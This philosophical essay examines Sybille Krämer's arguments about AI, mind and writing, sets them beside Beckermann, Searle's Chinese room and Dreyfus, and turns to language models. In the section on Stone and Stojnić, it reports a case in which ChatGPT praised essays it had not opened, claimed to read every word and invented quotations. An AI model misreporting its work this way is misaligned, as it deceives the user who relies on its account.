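Krämer defended her position at a symposium in Bonn in September 1992, on a panel about whether human beings are information-processing systems. The preface to the proceedings, VDI's *Künstliche Intelligenz Leitvorstellungen und Verantwortbarkeit* (1994), repeats the editors' view that connectionism differs from symbolic AI only in method, which supports her argument. Her historical account applies less well to connectionism, because a network that learns to tell a 7 from a 1 uses no rule that anyone wrote down. Written arithmetic therefore explains less about such a network than about a theorem prover.

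The step from "any species" to "no subject" has a more serious problem. Krämer calls the rationalists' concept of mind anthropocentric, by which she means that one cannot describe a mind without mentioning properties of the subject who has it. A creature from another planet could have those properties, and so could a self-conscious, responsible machine. A concept of mind can therefore fit every species and still require a subject. Her criticism applies to theorists who drop this requirement, but functionalists need not drop it.

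The wider concept of mind suggests the comparison in her title. Copernicus moved the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed human beings among the animals, and Freud denied that the conscious self is master of the mind. AI seems to take away another privilege, being the only creature with a mind, and Krämer traces the fear of AI to this loss. The question mark in her title is apt, because Copernicus and Darwin explained things people could observe, whereas a theorist who defines thinking as information processing has not thereby discovered that machines think. But nobody can refute the theory by pointing out that it hurts human pride.

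Krämer added that AI was almost marginal as a technology in use and explosive only as metaphysics. That is no longer true, because AI is now widely used in everyday life. The technology itself raises questions about who is responsible for a decision, whatever its users believe about minds.

### The moral price

Krämer says that the Enlightenment had a "non-intellectualist" concept of mind, which included the will and had the ability to act morally at its core. In her German wordplay, there can be *Wissen* (knowledge) only where there is *Gewissen* (conscience). If intelligence is just information processing, this connection disappears, and Krämer calls the new picture a "moral amputation". A program that allocates hospital beds could count as fully intelligent without being able to take responsibility for any of its decisions. Krämer thinks the world's problems call for courageous choices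 between values, which more efficient information processing cannot replace.

This is a reason to dislike the theory, but it does not show that the theory is false. Evolution would still have happened even if believing in it made people crueller. The harm also does not clearly follow from the theory. A psychologist who studies memory separately from conscience can still hold that people are responsible for what they do with their memories.

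Krämer ties the mind to the ability to act morally, not to good conduct. This suggests a good answer, though she does not give it herself, to another possible objection, that human beings can be intelligent without being moral, as a clever swindler is. The swindler still has the ability to act morally, which is why we blame him.

One could also reply that AI theorists are proposing a new concept of mind rather than reporting a discovery about minds. People may reasonably reject a concept because of how it would affect their lives. Krämer may have this in mind, since she calls the theory metaphysics and worries about our "self-portrait". But on this reading, her argument is a reason not to adopt the concept, and the computer model could still be the best explanation of how people reason.

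### Beckermann's answer

In 1994 Krämer herself published an opposing view in *Geist – Gehirn – künstliche Intelligenz*, a volume that came out of a lecture series at the Free University of Berlin, according to Open Library's *Geist, Gehirn, künstliche Intelligenz* (1994). Her own chapter was about mind without consciousness. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner contributed *Über die Mechanisierbarkeit der Gefühle* (1994), on whether feelings can be mechanized, and Beckermann asked whether the computer is a model of the mind.

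Beckermann starts from Descartes' claim that reason is a universal instrument and asks whether a machine could be one. Turing's universal machine can compute every computable arithmetic function, but thinking is more than arithmetic. In 1930 Kurt Gödel showed that, for first-order logic, a formula follows from given premises exactly when it can be derived from them in a suitable calculus. In 1965 J. A. Robinson published an efficient method for such derivations that was easy to run on a computer. If every problem amounts to deriving a formula from premises, a computer running Robinson's method is a universal problem solver in Descartes' sense.

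The frame problem was an obstacle, which Beckermann explains with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a locked room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is also on the wagon and explodes. The designers then build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions. When the bomb goes off, this robot is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, is still listing thousands of them when its time runs out.

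A program called STRIPS avoided part of the difficulty by leaving every fact as it was unless an action changed it. But an action can change many things, and the robot must find the relevant ones in time. Beckermann, following the philosopher John Haugeland, blames sentence-like representations. Suppose that town A is 100 km north of town B and 200 km north-west of town C. Someone who puts the towns on a map can see roughly where B and C lie relative to each other and measure that they are about 147 km apart. A program that stores only these two facts as sentences has to derive this, and may have to do the same for countless other facts.

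Beckermann concludes that classical AI programs are not adequate models of the mind, but he still thinks they matter. He compares them to Descartes's mechanical models of the body. Descartes wrongly explained digestion as grinding and sieving, because physiology needed a chemistry that did not yet exist, but his models persuaded later scientists that living things have a natural explanation. AI programs may do the same for thinking. This is the best reply to Krämer in the volume, because it makes the failures of particular models look like the early stages of a successful science. However, it is only an analogy. The history of physiology gives some reason to expect an explanation of problem solving, but we cannot infer from it whether that explanation will include self-consciousness.

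The two philosophers' objections to classical AI also differ in kind. Beckermann predicts that programs built on sentence-like representations will be too slow to act sensibly, a problem that a different design could avoid. Krämer sets no limit on what machines can do, because she grants that a machine can carry out any process that someone has fully formalized. A robot that rescued its battery every time would not count against her view, since she would still ask whether it was a subject. But she does not say in the 1992 essay what evidence would show that a machine had become one.

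## Understanding: Krämer compared with Searle and Dreyfus

When Krämer wrote her 1992 essay, two American philosophers had already given well-known accounts of what a computer lacks. John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, however well the machine performs. Hubert Dreyfus argued that programs made of explicit rules would perform badly, because human skill does not consist of rules. Krämer agrees with parts of both accounts but values rule-following more highly than either man does.

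### The Chinese room

Searle presented his thought experiment in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). He wanted to refute the computer theory of mind, according to Nimtz's *Das Chinesische Zimmer* (2012). Searle imagines himself in a closed room. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook tells him which characters to send back. Larsson (1992) explains in the Swedish journal *Filosofisk tidskrift* that the work may be long and complicated, but the instructions are complete enough for Searle to follow without knowing the language. A Chinese speaker outside reads the answers and concludes that someone in the room understands Chinese, but Searle insists that nobody does.

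The man in the room does what a computer does when it runs a program. If he does not come to understand Chinese in this way, a computer does not either. Searle later put the argument into premises:

1. A program consists of syntax, that is, of rules that refer only to the form of symbols.
2. Minds have meanings. A thought about rain, for example, is about rain.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for meaning.

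Running a program is therefore not sufficient for having a mind. Searle's target was strong AI, and with it functionalism. As Müller notes, he accepted the more modest view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, which he called "weak AI". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the computer scientist Pat Hayes had by 1991 defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle.

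Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Defenders of the systems reply say that Searle is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know which character means "rain".

This answer assumes that Searle would notice any understanding inside him. But suppose someone asks him in English whether he likes tea, and he says no. Someone else asks in Chinese, and the memorized rules lead him to write that he loves it. The Chinese answers seem to come from a second person, whose preferences Searle does not share or even know about. A defender of the systems reply can say that this second system understands Chinese. Searle has not ruled this out, but the systems reply gives little reason to believe it.

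The robot reply is that the computer needs contact with the world. Engineers could put it in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbol for tea is connected with actual tea. Searle answers that the camera would only send the man more symbols, and he would move the robot's arms without knowing it. He also points out that adding a causal connection with the world concedes that a program alone is not enough for understanding. Someone who accepts this can still believe that a machine could understand.

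### Skill, the body and the background

Dreyfus began from human skill. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption that competence consists of facts and rules that a programmer could write down. A programmer who wants a robot to stand at the right distance from the person it is talking to might choose one metre, but people stand closer in a noisy room and further away from someone with a cold. The programmer can add rules for these cases, but those rules will have exceptions too. People do not need to keep adding rules, because they rely on a background of practices they acquired by growing up among others.

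With his brother Stuart, Dreyfus also described how people stop relying on rules as they become skilled. A beginner changes gear at the speed the instructor named, whereas an experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine, without consulting a rule. Dreyfus held that having once learned rules is no evidence that an expert still follows them, even unconsciously, as a cognitivist might reply.

Barbara Becker and Christoph Lischka made a similar argument in the VDI report of Cremers and colleagues. They cite Dreyfus but rely mainly on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. For Merleau-Ponty, the body is both a physical object and a person's access to the world. Someone who reaches for a cup in the dark knows where it is by being able to reach it, and might form a representation of its position only afterwards. Becker and Lischka conclude that AI researchers who start from representations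 mistake a product of bodily experience for its basis. They knew that some researchers had begun to work on AI without representations, but thought even this work left out how person and world shape each other.

They also criticize expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions, because the developers turn one person's practice into a general standard and leave out whatever does not fit. Even someone who follows a rigid rule adds something of her own. A nurse who has to ask every patient about pain will put the question differently to a frightened child. This shows that a rule does not fix every detail of what people do, but it does not show that a machine could never adapt to a child.

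Dreyfus's account explains driving better than algebra. If people cope mostly without representations, he still has to explain how they come to state facts and prove theorems. Krämer's history of writing gives part of an answer, because it treats formal reasoning as a practical skill of working with signs on paper. She and Dreyfus are therefore less opposed than they seem, since he is concerned with what resists formalization and she studies what people gain by it.

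### One set of questions for all three

| Question | Searle | Dreyfus | Krämer in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the machine lack? | Meaning, because a program works only with form | A body, skills and a background of shared practice | The self-consciousness and responsibility of a subject |
| Does this limit what it can do? | No, since the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker | Yes, if it works by explicit rules | No, wherever someone has fully formalized the task |
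| What would close the gap? | A physical system with the same causal powers as a brain | Learning through bodily involvement, not more rules | She does not say |

Searle and Krämer both describe a person who handles signs without understanding them. Searle uses the man in the room to show what a program lacks. Krämer's example is someone doing written arithmetic, and she sees the ability to ignore meaning for a while as a human achievement that made higher mathematics possible. The person doing arithmetic usually knows that she is calculating and can say what the result is for, whereas the man in the room does not know that he is answering questions.

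Krämer holds that thinking is spread across people, symbols and instruments. In the Chinese room, the larger system includes the people who wrote the rulebook and those who read the answers, and they understand Chinese. Krämer can therefore say that the exchange as a whole involves understanding without attributing any to the room. So her view doesn't commit her to the systems reply, even if the rulebook might be part of understanding Chinese in the way that paper and tables are part of a calculation.

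There is little evidence that Searle or Dreyfus influenced Krämer. Neither her 1992 essay nor her 2025 article on language models lists either man in its references, although in the essays on either side of the 1992 one, Kemmerling lists a book by Searle, and Becker and Lischka list one by Dreyfus. Rosemarie Rheinwald asked in the subtitle of her 1991 article, which dblp lists in the same issue as Krämer's, whether computer programs are syntactic or semantic. Searle's question was therefore familiar to scholars around Krämer, and she may well have known his answer. The editors of the VDI report, not Krämer, put her in the same group as the Dreyfus brothers, and the likeness they saw is not evidence of influence.

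### Chatbots and the two sides of written language

Krämer returned to the subject once chatbots could write fluent prose. In *Die Nicht-Vernunft der Chatbots* ("The non-reason of chatbots"), a talk in Cologne in January 2024, she argued that they produce plausible text without understanding it. She said that people and machines differ in what they are but resemble each other in how they operate. In support she quoted the mathematician A. N. Whitehead, who thought that civilization advances as people become able to do more things without thinking about them.

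Krämer's fullest account is her 2025 article *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?*, which asks how chatbots can give apt answers if they neither understand language nor have access to the world. She answers that a written text has two sides. For a human reader it consists of words and sentences with content, while for a machine it consists of tokens, short strings of characters that follow one another with measurable frequencies. Writers produce these regularities without knowing it, just as planets keep to their orbits without calculating them. The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov analysed such patterns in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as early as 1913. In *Der Stachel des Digitalen*, Krämer adds that fluent readers have to be blind to these patterns, because anyone who attended to letter frequencies would be unable to follow the story.

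A language model estimates the probability of the next token from the tokens before it:

P(xₙ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ₋₁)

The chatbot chooses a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. To make good estimates, the model represents tokens as points in a space. Krämer's example is the German word *Bank*, which can mean a financial institution or a park bench. Suppose the space has only two axes, one for finance and one for parks, with "credit" at (6, 1) and "pond" at (1, 6). In a sentence about customers and loans, the model might place *Bank* at (5, 1). The distance to "credit" is then 1 and the distance to "pond" about 6.4, so words about money become more likely to follow. Near "trees" and "children playing", *Bank* would move towards "pond", so the machine computes a difference in distance where a reader understands a difference in meaning.

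Krämer explains a chatbot's apt answers partly by its training texts, which contain a large part of what people have written about the world. Patterns across these texts carry information that no single sentence states. A model trained on enough texts about Europe, she says, can estimate the distance from Palermo to Berlin even if none of them mentions it. People also rate the model's answers during training, which steers it towards acceptable ones. Finally, Krämer thinks a chatbot's text informs users only because they interpret it, just as an airport display informs passengers only because they read its signs as arrivals and departures.

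She compares the two sides of a text, its content and its statistics, to the drawing that people can see as a duck or as a rabbit, but never as both at once. People can't see the drawing as a tortoise, so neither view is arbitrary. Similarly, the content and the statistics both belong to the text.

Two of Krämer's technical claims need correcting. She writes that the space in which a model represents tokens has as many axes as the model has parameters, but it has far fewer. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and represented each token with 12,288 numbers. She also calls tokens meaningless, although many common words are single tokens. Her argument still holds, because the model receives each token only as an identifying number and has to learn its relations to other tokens from text.

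### From written rules to learned patterns

Krämer still holds the central idea of her earlier work: manipulating symbols without interpreting them is productive, people did it long before computers existed, and doing it well does not make a machine a model of the mind. But language models differ from written arithmetic in ways that weaken the comparison.

In the 1990s, Krämer distinguished operative writing, such as algebra, from alphabetic writing, which people use to communicate. Chatbots operate on ordinary prose, so she now speaks of one kind of writing that people and machines divide up differently. A person can write down and follow the rules of a calculus, whereas training a chatbot adjusts billions of numbers. Krämer acknowledges that the criteria a trained model uses remain a black box. She would like to place chatbots in the tradition of Leibniz's combinatorics, but admits that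 token statistics do not build complex expressions from parts by fixed rules, as formal languages do.

Chatbots also differ from written multiplication in that no proof guarantees their answers are correct. Someone multiplying on paper can safely ignore what the digits mean because a proof can show that the method always gives the right product. A likely continuation of a text can be false, so chatbot users have to understand what they read and check it.

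Language models support Dreyfus's claim that explicit rules were the wrong starting point, because they acquire abilities that no programmer could have written down as rules. But they acquire these abilities from text, without a body or a childhood. This counts against the view that fluent language requires bodily involvement, though human understanding may still require it.

### Meaningful text without a mind

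Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, separate the meaning of a chatbot's sentences from the question of whether the chatbot has a mind. They start from three claims that cannot all be true:

- Chatbots produce meaningful language.
- Meaningful language requires an intention to communicate.
- Chatbots have no such intentions.

They reject the claim about intention. In one of their cases, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays it had not opened, assured her that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written. We can call these statements false only if we accept that they meant something.

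What a person's words mean on a particular occasion can also differ from what the person intends. Someone who wants to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat", using the word "bat" without intending to. A doctor may mistakenly send a nurse a message about a test at four o'clock that was meant for the doctor's child, and a nurse who acts on it can rightly say that she followed instructions. In both cases, however, a person with intentions produced the words, so the examples do not show that language could have meaning if nobody had ever intended anything. Stone and Stojnić can accept this, because on their view a chatbot's words get their meaning partly from a causal history that leads back to human speakers.

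This argument is only a limited challenge to Searle. The sheets that leave the Chinese room contain meaningful Chinese, and he denied only that anyone inside understands it. But the argument causes a problem for his explanation that people attribute meaning to machines because tools extend their makers' purposes. That explanation works for an automatic weather report, whose designers decided what each phrase should convey, but no designer decided that "those pieces" should refer to Guinzburg's essays.

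Krämer could also accept most of it, since she counts content as a real side of written language. The disagreement is about what the machine does with content. Stone and Stojnić describe the same process for "racket", which can mean a piece of sports equipment or a noise, as Krämer does for *Bank*. They treat the model's ability to separate the two uses as part of what makes its output real words. Krämer says that distances have taken the place of meaning. The mechanism alone does not settle which description is better.

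In *Does Writing have a Future?*, published in the same journal as Krämer's article, David Gunkel disputes the concept of meaning behind such criticism. He calls it "logocentrism", the idea that words express a speaker's thoughts about things outside language. He takes from Roland Barthes the view that meaning arises when someone reads a text, and from Jacques Derrida the view that signs refer to other signs. A dictionary, for example, explains words only with more words. Gunkel agrees that ChatGPT does not understand what it writes, but denies that this makes its texts meaningless or sets them apart from human ones.

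The dictionary is a weak example because it helps only people who already know some words, and children learn their first words by pointing, eating and playing. Krämer's reply to Gunkel is similar. She shares his criticism of logocentrism but thinks he treats chatbots as a model of human discourse, much as earlier researchers treated the computer as a model of the mind. Human beings, she says, are bodies with a metabolism and live among other bodies, so their world does not consist of text. In 1992 she had distinguished people from machines by self-consciousness and responsibility. Here she distinguishes them by embodied life, which brings her closer to Dreyfus and to Becker and Lischka.

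Her position on understanding is also less clear than the word "meaning-blind" suggests. Durt and Krämer's *Introduction* to the journal issue describes it as a third position, beyond blindness and sensitivity to meaning. In her article, she writes that language models belong to software that develops "non-human forms of meaning, understanding, cognition, and intelligence". If so, chatbots are blind only to meaning as people grasp it, and someone who believes in machine understanding could agree. *Introduction* also reports a study by Hadi Asghari and Filip Biały, who tested seven language models on theories of justice. One model showed sophisticated comprehension, while others gave confused or generic answers. Asghari and Biały suggest that models may have internal networks of concepts, which would make "token statistics" an incomplete description of what the models do.

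Searle would say that an AI system can write a computer-checkable proof of a conjecture that mathematicians have long failed to settle without understanding mathematics, since he never took performance as evidence of understanding. Krämer can point out that checking a proof needs no interpretation. But no known step-by-step procedure leads to such a proof, and a mathematician who found it would have to see which ideas were worth pursuing. Finding it is strong evidence of understanding if understanding is the ability to use concepts correctly in new problems, but not if understanding also requires conscious experience or a life among other people. Krämer would have to say which of these she means before anyone could test her claim that chatbots do not understand.
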